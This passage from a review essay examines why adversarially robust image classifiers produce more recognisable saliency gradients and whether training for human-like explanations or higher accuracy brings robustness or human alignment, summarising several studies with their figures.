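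A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight the background, since realistic images also vary in their backgrounds. The study therefore separates the *signal*, the parts of a picture that carry information about its label, from the *distractor*, the parts that are independent of the label. It proves that the best possible classifier, one that gives the true probability of each class, has a gradient of zero on the distractor. It then hypothesises that people recognise a gradient when it is confined to the signal. As a partial test, the researchers added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

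Most of the other tests used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The researchers estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. They then added noise along the manifold or perpendicular to it and measured how much each network's output changed. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks passed through three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
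|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than along it | About the same as with standard training | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned | Lower than along it | Still about the same | High | Recognisable |
| Excessive | Very low | Falling | Falling steeply | Less recognisable |

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier. In the excessive regime, the network has little off-manifold sensitivity left to remove. Stronger training then makes it insensitive to realistic changes too, including those that turn one class into another, so it loses accuracy.

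This account predicts that a network can gain some robustness without losing accuracy, as long as the data leave some directions unused. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem with one strong feature and many weak ones, where random noise spreads the data across every combination of the weak features' values. No direction within the weak features is therefore off the manifold, and a network can become robust to changes in them only by ignoring information that helps predict the label. Whether a network can gain some robustness without losing accuracy thus depends on the dataset.

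The researchers admit they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to the middle regime. Their measure of recognisability is also indirect. They compared each gradient with the direction that makes a picture more probable. That direction can include background detail, so the comparison is a better test of whether gradients follow the data manifold than of whether they follow the signal alone. Some datasets may have no distractor. If most ships in a dataset are on water, the water carries information about the label, and a gradient that marks the water is correct by this account, even if a person would prefer it to mark the ship.

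### The norm that limits the attack

Adversarial training can favour different gradients depending on how it limits the attacker. An attack that may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can change a linear score by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, as in the three-pixel example. Training against such attacks therefore acts roughly like a penalty on that sum, which is the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm, training acts roughly like a penalty on the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm.

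An $\ell_1$ penalty encourages gradients with many zeros. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have a Euclidean length of 1, so a penalty on length is the same for both. Their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 1.4, so an $\ell_1$ penalty is lower for (1, 0), which is zero at the second pixel. Statisticians use the same penalty on a model's weights so that the model relies on only a few variables.

Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks, which have a single hidden layer. Suppose that the numbers of training examples and hidden neurons grow without limit, while the attack size and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink towards zero at suitable rates. Some sequence of the best networks then approaches a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. Many classifiers may share that lowest loss. The theorem shows that training selects one that minimizes

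$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f].$$

The first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over the data, whose density is $\mu$. In the second, $[f]$ measures how large the weights must be to represent the classifier, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size. Among classifiers that fit the data equally well, robust training therefore favours one with a small $\ell_1$ gradient, much as the penalty did with the two-pixel networks.

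The theorem covers two classes and assumes that training finds the best weights. It also uses a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses. Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for some deeper networks but have not proved them.

They ran experiments on deeper networks instead. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training against larger $\ell_\infty$ perturbations produced gradients with smaller $\ell_1$ norms and more entries close to zero. Even training against small perturbations, which hardly affected clean accuracy, made the gradients sparser. The counts of near-zero entries used fixed cut-offs, so they would also rise if a gradient only shrank. The Hoyer index is unaffected by such shrinking, because it depends only on the ratio of the $\ell_1$ norm to the Euclidean length, and it showed the same trend.

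The Hoyer index did not rise when Lunk and colleagues increased the weight decay or trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. This is good evidence that the $\ell_\infty$ limit causes the sparsity. It also suggests that sparsity is not the only reason robust networks have recognisable gradients, because methods that protect against $\ell_2$ perturbations can produce them too. Randomized smoothing does so, and Margeloiu and colleagues often obtained their clearest maps of skin lesions by training with $\ell_2$ limits.

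Sparsity also doesn't make a gradient meaningful. A map whose only bright pixel is in the background grass is as sparse as a map can be. The theorem describes how the remaining sensitivity is concentrated, but it doesn't guarantee that the sensitive pixels belong to the object.

### The size of the region a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that people would not recognize as anything. In most of their tests, "confidently" meant with a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, they started with random noise and repeatedly changed it in the direction of the gradient until the probability passed that threshold.

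They then estimated in how many directions the samples varied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions, $d$ is 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, $d$ is 36/18 = 2. If only one direction has any variance, $d$ is 1.

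A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. The participation ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 10 for real photographs of a class and about 3,060 for the region a standard network assigns to that class. An estimate based on distances between neighbouring samples gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was about 20 for photographs and over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for a standard ResNet-50. CLIP's regions for text prompts were similar in size, and its region for a string of random letters was about as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

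Regions that extend in so many directions could explain adversarial examples, because almost any picture would be close to the region of every class. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with a random ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of $D$ directions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

plus a term for the ellipsoid's limited width. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With 3,072 values, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all of them.

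In a test of the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the more robust networks had regions with lower participation ratios, and random pictures were further from those regions. Starting the search from real photographs gave slightly shorter but closely related distances. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250 on average, about 25 times the value for photographs.

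Few of the samples were recognisable. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the displayed samples was recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, whose ratios were 140, 133 and 80. Recognisable samples therefore appeared only in robust networks, and only in their smallest regions. The directions in which the samples varied most matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

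These results link a network's robustness to the pictures its gradients can produce from noise, and they show that even strong robustness produces recognisable pictures for only some classes. They are weaker evidence about the cause. Strictly, any region of above-90% probability in a continuous network has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread, and they start as random noise, which is already spread evenly in every direction. If a standard network reaches 90% after a tiny change, its samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio stays near 3,072. The ratio and the distance from noise to the region therefore both partly reflect how far the search moved, and some of the correlation between them may come from the method.

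The 90% cut-off also affects the networks differently. Standard networks often give correct CIFAR-10 predictions a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically give 60% to 70%. The robust networks' regions may be smaller partly because 90% is an unusually high probability for them.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of real photographs rather than the larger set of pictures that people accept. People would still call a photograph of a cat a cat after someone added faint speckle to it. Standard networks accept noise images, which shows that a large gap exists between what networks and people accept, but not that it is as wide as 10 against 3,060.

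### Interference between features

The remaining account looks inside the network, at layers whose features are in superposition. Because the directions for different features overlap there, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

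In the earlier two-neuron example, "whisker", "wheel" and "leaf" had directions 120 degrees apart. The reading for "whisker" is the whisker activation minus half the sum of the wheel and leaf activations, so its gradient with respect to the three features is (1, −0.5, −0.5). A saliency map for this reading would mark wheels and leaves half as strongly as whiskers. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can lower the reading by 0.4, twice as much as if the directions were perpendicular. Superposition could make a network both easier to attack and noisier in its gradients.

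*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attacks in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features in superposition when the features occur rarely, so Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data that varied in how rare the features were. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, meaning that a small perturbation increased their reconstruction error more. Training the networks against attacks reduced superposition.

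In these networks, changing superposition changed vulnerability, and training for robustness changed superposition. The first result is harder to interpret because making features rarer, which increases superposition, also changes the data used to test the attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have made the networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, which is the opposite of what they found. They also found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

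Experiments on full-sized networks have varied robustness and estimated superposition, but not the reverse, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in an ordinary ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet versions of this network trained against attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations and found that the more robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active features. They take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they know of no other way adversarial training could have produced this result. But a robust network's activations might vary mainly in a few directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how its features overlap.

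Strong attacks also activated more of the autoencoder's features, on average 351 instead of 126 in the last stage of the network. This would be expected if the attacks work through interference. But the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so other unfamiliar inputs might activate more features too.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by adding a narrow layer before a classifier's output. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. For a linear network with encoder $W_e$ and class directions $w_j$, the best $\ell_2$ attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

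$$W_e^\top(w_k - w_j).$$

Projected gradient descent found attacks that pointed in nearly this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is expected because the expression is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, with or without superposition. Superposition affects which inputs the attack changes. If the class directions were perpendicular, the attack would change only the evidence for classes $j$ and $k$, but when they overlap, it also changes evidence for unrelated classes, in ways that look arbitrary to a person.

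Attacks also transferred better between networks whose class directions were arranged similarly, with success rates rising from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues report that attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer had the structure their theory predicts. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary, a more cautious claim than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that it might be the main cause.

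The idea that superposition explains recognisable gradients is still mostly a proposal. Gorton and Lewis say superposition could explain, among other things, why robust networks are more interpretable, but they didn't measure whether networks with less superposition have clearer saliency maps.

### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same network. An attacker exploits interference by activating combinations of features that rarely occur in real data and so lie off the data manifold. Superposition may therefore be one source of the off-manifold sensitivity that robust training removes. The network could also be vulnerable because it relies on non-robust features, but that vulnerability is not necessarily off-manifold, since those features help predict the labels of real images.

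The alignment and off-manifold accounts make different predictions about backgrounds. A gradient that copies the whole picture has the highest alignment, while the off-manifold account predicts a blank gradient wherever the picture carries no information about the label. In the two-block pictures that Shah and colleagues built, robust networks' gradients marked the digit and left out the uninformative pattern, as the off-manifold account predicts. The predictions also differ for very strong robustness. For a classifier without biases, alignment always increases with distance, but the off-manifold account predicts that gradients become less recognisable once a network starts to ignore realistic changes. The CIFAR-10 results show that decline. Alignment only levelled off in Etmann and colleagues' MNIST networks, but the CIFAR-10 results use a different measure, so the two sets of results don't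 contradict each other.

The sparsity account makes a distinct prediction about how the type of attack used in training affects the gradient. Suppose the second pixel in the two-pixel data is always 0.9 times as bright as the first. A network can distinguish the realistic pictures equally well with the gradient (2, 0) or with one of about (1.1, 1.0), which lies along the manifold. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks should favour the first gradient because its $\ell_1$ norm is smaller (2 rather than 2.1), while training against $\ell_2$ attacks should favour the second because its Euclidean length is smaller (about 1.5 rather than 2). If photographs behave the same way, $\ell_\infty$ training should produce sparser gradients and $\ell_2$ training should produce gradients that look more like real pictures. Comparing networks trained against each type of attack, with similar accuracy and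 robustness, would test this.

The off-manifold account is harder to reconcile with the one based on regions. If off-manifold changes of any size had no effect on a network's output, it would classify a dog photograph buried in noise as confidently as the original. Its "dog" region would then extend in nearly all directions, yet Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks have regions with fewer effective dimensions. Both accounts can be right if robust networks are insensitive to small off-manifold changes near real photographs but become less confident far away from them. The proof in the off-manifold account is consistent with this because it covers only small noise. For the same reason, a clear gradient at a photograph is little evidence of how the network treats pictures unlike any in its training data.

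## Does training for better explanations make a network robust?

The second claim in premise 3 is that a network with recognisable explanations is robust. Comparing robust and standard networks can't test this, because the robust ones got their clearer gradients from training meant to make them robust. A proper test is to train a network to have better explanations, without training it to resist attacks, and then attack it.

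Projected gradient descent and similar attacks follow the network's gradient, so a training method that alters the gradient may send the attack in the wrong direction without making the network more robust. Researchers call this problem *obfuscated gradients*. The network looks robust until someone tries a stronger attack or one that doesn't use gradients.

### Smaller gradients

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, credit Ross and Doshi-Velez's input-gradient penalty with protecting networks against several gradient-based attacks and making their gradient maps look more interpretable. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) dispute the second effect in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, saying that such penalties do not produce perceptually aligned gradients. Even if both effects are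 real, the clearer maps may not cause the robustness, because a small gradient itself protects against small changes to the input.

The *gap* is the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient gives the approximate distance to the decision boundary. For the three-pixel cat picture, whose gradient is (4, −2, 1), this distance is 0.087. With the same gap, a gradient of (1, −2, 4) would give a different saliency map but the same distance, while halving the original gradient to (2, −1, 0.5) would double the distance without changing the map's pattern.

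The gradient's direction can still matter indirectly. Suppose a linear score has to change by 10 between a dog photograph and a cat photograph that are 20 apart. If the gradient points straight from one to the other, its length must be 0.5. If the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that line is 0.1, its length must be 5, and an attacker can change the score ten times as much with a change of the same size to the image. Training gradients to point towards pictures of other classes might therefore make a network robust, whether or not people can recognise anything in the gradients.

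### Training towards target gradients

Ganz and colleagues trained the direction of the gradient and left its length free. For each training picture $x$ and each class $c$ they prepared a target gradient $g_c(x)$, and they added a term to the usual loss:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{c}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The classifier never sees a perturbed picture during training.

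Three kinds of target point from the picture towards a representative $r_c$ of the class, so that $g_c(x) = r_c - x$. The representative is a single arbitrary training picture, the average of all the class's pictures, or the class's most similar picture from a limited sample. The fourth kind comes from a *diffusion model*, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the direction in which a noisy picture $x_t$ becomes more probable, either as a picture of a given class or as a picture of any kind. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives the direction that makes the label more probable:

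$$\nabla \log p(y\,|\,x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t\,|\,y) - \nabla \log p(x_t).$$

Ganz and colleagues used a medium amount of noise because the two estimates are nearly identical when there is little noise and bear little relation to the particular picture when there is a lot.

They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so obfuscated gradients probably don't explain the results. The table gives the percentages for CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The two architectures are ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

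| Training | ResNet-18: clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Transformer: clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Target: one picture | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Target: class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Target: most similar picture | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
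| Target: diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

The ResNet-18 trained on diffusion targets came within about five points of adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ attack, though it lost 15 points of clean accuracy. The transformer trained on diffusion targets did better than its adversarially trained counterparts under the $\ell_2$ attack and had higher clean accuracy than even the standard transformer. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, a ResNet-18 trained on diffusion targets reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 66.0% under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with about 55% and 46% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the two methods were nearly equal under that attack, at 29.3% and 30.5%.

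When Ganz and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the gradients became more recognisable and the networks more robust. Adding the same term to TRADES raised robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack from 43.5% to 45.8%. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on a picture and on its perturbed copy.

These results show that training towards such targets can make a network robust, but they are weaker evidence that recognisable gradients cause the robustness. The researchers judged that the transformers trained on the three simpler targets had more recognisable gradients than the standard transformer, but these transformers reached at most 15.5% robust accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack and almost none under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

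The targets may also make the network robust by making it smooth. The function $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_c\|^2$ has the gradient $r_c - x$. If the representatives are fixed and a network matched these targets in both length and direction, it would score each class by how close the picture is to that class's representative, up to a constant. The difference between the scores for classes $c$ and $d$ would then have the constant gradient $r_c - r_d$, which points from one representative to the other. Such a classifier is very smooth, which could protect it even if the representatives were poor examples of their classes. Consistent with this, using one arbitrary picture per class as the representative worked about as well as using the class average.

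Diffusion targets raise a similar problem because the diffusion model may pass some robustness to the student. The targets approximate the gradient of the best possible classifier for noisy pictures, and that classifier can't rely on patterns that the noise hides. Randomized smoothing makes networks robust in much the same way. Ganz and colleagues rejected targets from adversarially trained networks because of the same risk that robustness would pass to the student.

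They also tried their method on artificial data, where the two classes form alternating clusters along a straight line in a plane. Both training methods gave perfect clean accuracy, but an attack too small to reach the other class's clusters reduced accuracy to 0% after standard training and to 75.5% after training on the most similar example. A gradient with only two entries contains nothing a person could recognise, so an aligned gradient here is one that follows the data. This fits the off-manifold account better than any account that depends on human perception.

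Ganz and colleagues did not report the lengths of the gradients or train a network on meaningless targets, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect came from the targets' content and how much came from simply constraining the gradient.

### Scrambled targets

Noack and colleagues had already run a control of that kind. They trained a new network to match the direction of saliency maps for the true class, which came from an adversarially trained network. Unlike Ganz and colleagues, they also penalised the gradient's length. In most comparisons, they made the maps with SmoothGrad and set the weaker values to zero. For the control, they shuffled the pixels of each map, which kept its values but destroyed the pattern.

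The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The broader penalty in the second row shrinks the gradients of all the classes and uses no targets.

| Training | Clean | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Penalty on all gradients | 85.41 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Maps from a standard network | 84.39 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
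| Shuffled maps from the robust network | 85.70 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Maps from the robust network | 85.69 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| The robust network itself | 90.34 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

Under the smaller attack, shuffled maps gave 28 points of robust accuracy and intact maps gave 46, so well over half the gain didn't depend on what the maps showed. Under the larger attack, shuffled maps gave almost no robust accuracy, while intact maps still gave 14 points. The broader penalty made gradients smaller than the intact maps did but gave less protection, so gradient size can't account for the whole effect.

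On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of each map's pixels. The more they shuffled, the less robust the network became, even though its gradients also shrank. This is the best evidence here that the gradient's direction affects robustness independently of its size.

The direction may not have to be one people recognise. The useful maps came from a network that adversarial training had already made robust, and they give a new network information about which pixels that robust network depends on. SmoothGrad maps from a standard network did no better than shuffled ones.

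Noack and colleagues reply that the new network's robustness doesn't come only from copying a robust network. SmoothGrad maps usually made better targets than plain gradients from the same network, which they attribute to the maps being easier to interpret. On MNIST, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.25, the new network reached 41.2% robust accuracy, compared with 32.1% for the network that supplied its maps. But SmoothGrad averages gradients, so the new network may have copied a smoothed, and therefore more robust, version of the old one. The attacks were also fairly weak, at 40 steps of projected gradient descent, so they may overstate all of these robust accuracies.

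### Boxes, masks and copies of the picture

Boxes and outlines drawn by people avoid the problem of a robust teacher. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) used them as saliency maps to alter training pictures. The method moves each colour value by up to 8/255 in the direction opposite to the map. The changes are mostly random at first and depend more on the map as training goes on. When the map is a box, the method slightly darkens the object and brightens everything else.

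On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs with a box around each object, a standard network kept 1.0% accuracy under an attack of 1/255. Training with the boxes raised this to 9.8%, but training with random noise raised it to 9.5%. Outlines had a slightly larger advantage over noise on a set of flower photographs. Under an attack of 3/255, accuracy there was 34.2% with standard training, 36.2% with noise and 38.9% with outlines, compared with 70.3% with adversarial training. Mangla and colleagues used only five attack steps, so a stronger attack might erase these gains.

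CIFAR-10 has no bounding boxes, so Mangla and colleagues took saliency maps from other networks. Under an attack of 2/255, robust accuracy was 10.4% with standard training, 22.9% with added noise, and 26.8% with the best maps, which came from an adversarially trained network. With guided-backpropagation maps from standard networks, it was below 3%. They conclude that better saliency maps give more robust networks. However, most of the benefit came from adding noise, and their method does not constrain the new network's own explanations, so it tests premise 3 only indirectly.

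In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) used *gradient-feature alignment*, training networks so that the gradient of the loss pointed in the same direction as the input picture. They did the same for the features in several layers. If the alignment is perfect, a small change perpendicular to the picture barely affects the loss. They set aside parallel changes, arguing that these mostly strengthen features already present.

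A two-pixel example shows why that is risky. Let the score for the true label be $26 - 3x_1 - 4x_2$, where a positive score counts as correct. The picture (3, 4) has a score of 1, and the gradient of its loss points along (3, 4), so the alignment is perfect. But brightening both pixels by 4% brings the score to zero. In general, if the loss gradient points along the picture, scaling the picture up raises the loss and so weakens the evidence for the label.

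Lin and colleagues nevertheless report large gains for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It beat adversarial training by up to 24.7 points against a one-step attack and by up to 15.2 points against APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes. DeepFool, which uses gradients to search for the nearest decision boundary, needed perturbations 20 to 30 times as large to cause an error. That increase may partly reflect misleading gradients. The tests also included Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients are less likely to explain the whole gain. The alignment generalized poorly, with a cosine of about 0.94 on the training set and 0.54 on the test set.

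### Explanations that resist change

Researchers can also train for explanation stability, whatever the explanation looks like. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved that one kind of stability prevents errors. They used methods such as CAM and integrated gradients, whose map values add up to the class score, apart from a scaling factor. Write $I_c(x)$ for the map of class $c$, $y$ for the true label and $k$ for the wrong label that an attack produces by changing $x$ to $x'$. Then

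$$\|I_y(x) - I_y(x')\|_1 + \|I_k(x) - I_k(x')\|_1 \;\ge\; f_y(x) - f_k(x).$$

Suppose the dog score is 6 and the cat score is 2. To change the label from "dog" to "cat", an attacker must move the two scores by at least 4 in total. The values in each map add up to its score, so the maps must also change by at least 4 in total. If training keeps their combined change below 4, the label can't flip. Limiting changes to the dog map alone isn't enough, because the attacker can leave the dog score at 6 and raise the cat score to 7.

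Boopathy and colleagues therefore searched during training for the perturbation that most changed the maps, and penalised changes in the maps of the true class and its rivals. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 27.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training and 6.5% for a network trained to keep only the true class's map stable. On MNIST, with an attack of 0.3, their network scored 79.0%, below the 89.0% for adversarial training but above the 12.5% for the network trained on the true class's map alone. Including rival classes did not help a smaller CIFAR-10 network, which scored 21.5% with them and 26.5% without. Each figure comes from only 200 test pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

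The attacks ran for 200 steps. Boopathy and colleagues looked for two signs of obfuscated gradients and found neither. One-step attacks did not work better than longer ones, and larger perturbations did more damage. This is reassuring, though these main tests still relied on gradients.

Stability and robustness are linked in this case, largely by definition. The maps add up to the scores, so the scores can't change unless the maps do, and making all the relevant maps more stable also makes the prediction more stable. This works even if the maps aren't recognisable. The method also trains on perturbed pictures, so it is closely related to adversarial training.

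Other kinds of stability can change without affecting robustness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, measured how well a map resists an attacker who tries to make it look like the map of a different picture. As they strengthened TRADES training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 34.9%, but the attack on the maps stayed almost as effective relative to the starting distance between a map and its target. It removed about 40% of that distance in the standard network and 38% in the most robust one. The distance left after the attack nearly doubled, which made the two kinds of robustness seem to rise together, but the maps had also started further apart.

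Chen and colleagues then developed a training method that acts directly on this map distance. It made explanations easier to manipulate but left robust accuracy unchanged. This is consistent with the inequality above, which limits only attacks that change the label, because an attack on an explanation can change the map without changing the label. So a network can lose explanation stability without becoming easier to fool. Because the method lowered stability, the result is weaker evidence about whether raising stability would improve robustness.

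### Which properties bring robustness with them

The properties that reliably make a network robust all limit how quickly one class's score can overtake another's as the input changes. One is a gradient that is small relative to the gap between the class scores. Another is having stable explanation maps for both the true class and its rivals. Gradients that point towards other classes probably have the same effect, because the network can then separate the classes without steep changes in its scores.

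A map that covers the object, or stays steady for only one class, does not limit the scores in this way. A gradient that resembles the picture doesn't either, unless something also keeps the picture far from the decision boundary. Recognisability is the hardest property to judge, because the most useful recognisable targets came from robust networks or from models trained on noisy pictures. The transformers with clearer gradients but little robustness suggest that recognisability alone isn't enough. The second claim in premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule, although training for some kinds of explanation does make networks considerably harder to fool.

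A cleaner test would compare two groups of networks with equally long gradients and equally large gaps. One group would be trained on targets that people recognise, and the other on targets that look like noise but point just as directly towards other classes. If both groups were equally robust, recognisability would be a by-product of the directions that protect a network, not a cause of the protection.

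## Do more accurate networks rely on the features people use?

Premise 4 states that networks become more accurate by using the features people use. If so, nobody would need to train networks on human outlines or maps, because a network would come to use human features by learning to label more photographs correctly. Researchers have tested this by comparing trained networks of different accuracy with people. Some check whether a network and a person rely on the same parts of a photograph. Others check whether the two group pictures in the same way or make the same mistakes, or whether people can understand the network's internal features. The answer depends a good deal on which comparison is used. Nearly all the evidence concerns networks that recognise objects in photographs.

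### Importance maps from a clicking game

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks with people. The networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers, and models trained on extra data or trained to withstand noise or attacks.

The human maps came from two games. In Clicktionary, one player selects the parts of a photograph that seem most important for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe replaces the second player with a neural network. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player selected it. Clicktionary covers 200 photographs and ClickMe covers 196,499.

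For each network, the researchers computed input gradients and measured their rank correlation with the human maps. They then divided the average correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means that the network's gradients match the human maps as closely as the maps from the two halves match each other. A raw correlation of 0.25 gives a score of 38%.

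No ordinary network scored higher than DenseNet121, at 38%, and alignment declined among networks that were more accurate than it. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was only 63% accurate. People mostly marked parts of objects, such as an animal's face or the spade of a shovel, while the networks' maps highlighted more of the surroundings. Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the centre and is the same for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map.

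These scores compare human maps with networks' gradients, so they may be low because the gradients are noisy. In tests by Nourelahi and colleagues, for instance, robust networks were significantly better at locating objects only when the maps were gradient-based. An updated comparison in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) suggests that noise does matter. The best-aligned network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose smoothed gradients captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Alignment dropped steeply among networks more accurate than that one.

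Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not use gradients. They showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against a scrambled background. Each person had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture contained an animal. Networks classified the same pictures, and the team compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels were shown. BagNet33 was again closer to people than far more accurate networks were, and no other network matched people better. So noisy gradients can't be the whole explanation, although a partly hidden object on a scrambled background is an unusual input for a network and may affect some networks more than others.

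The researchers describe their results as a trade-off, and draw a frontier through the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. Such a frontier always slopes downwards, because any network that another beats on both measures is left off it. The slope would appear even if accuracy and alignment were unrelated, so it does not by itself show that one falls as the other rises. The comparison between ConvNeXt and BagNet33 is more informative, because nearly 23 extra points of accuracy brought no gain in alignment. This is a problem for premise 4 whether or not alignment falls.

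Fel and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because the most accurate networks have found useful features that people miss, or because they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors. Either way, the extra accuracy would come from something other than the features people use.

### Training towards human maps and human gaze

A missing correlation between accuracy and alignment doesn't mean that a network has to give up one to get the other. To test this, Fel and colleagues trained four networks with a method they call the *neural harmonizer*. It adds a penalty for differences between the network's gradient map $g$ and the human map $\phi$:

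$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\|_2 .$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss plus a small penalty on large weights. $P_i$ reduces a map to one of several resolutions, so the two maps are compared both in outline and in detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign keeps only the values above average. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient and compares only the regions marked as important in each map. For training photographs without a human map, the network minimized only $L_{\text{class}}$.

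A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4 points. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. Some of the transformer's gain in accuracy may come from the training recipe rather than the harmonizer, since the researchers confirmed only for VGG16 and ResNet-50 that the recipe alone gave the published accuracy.

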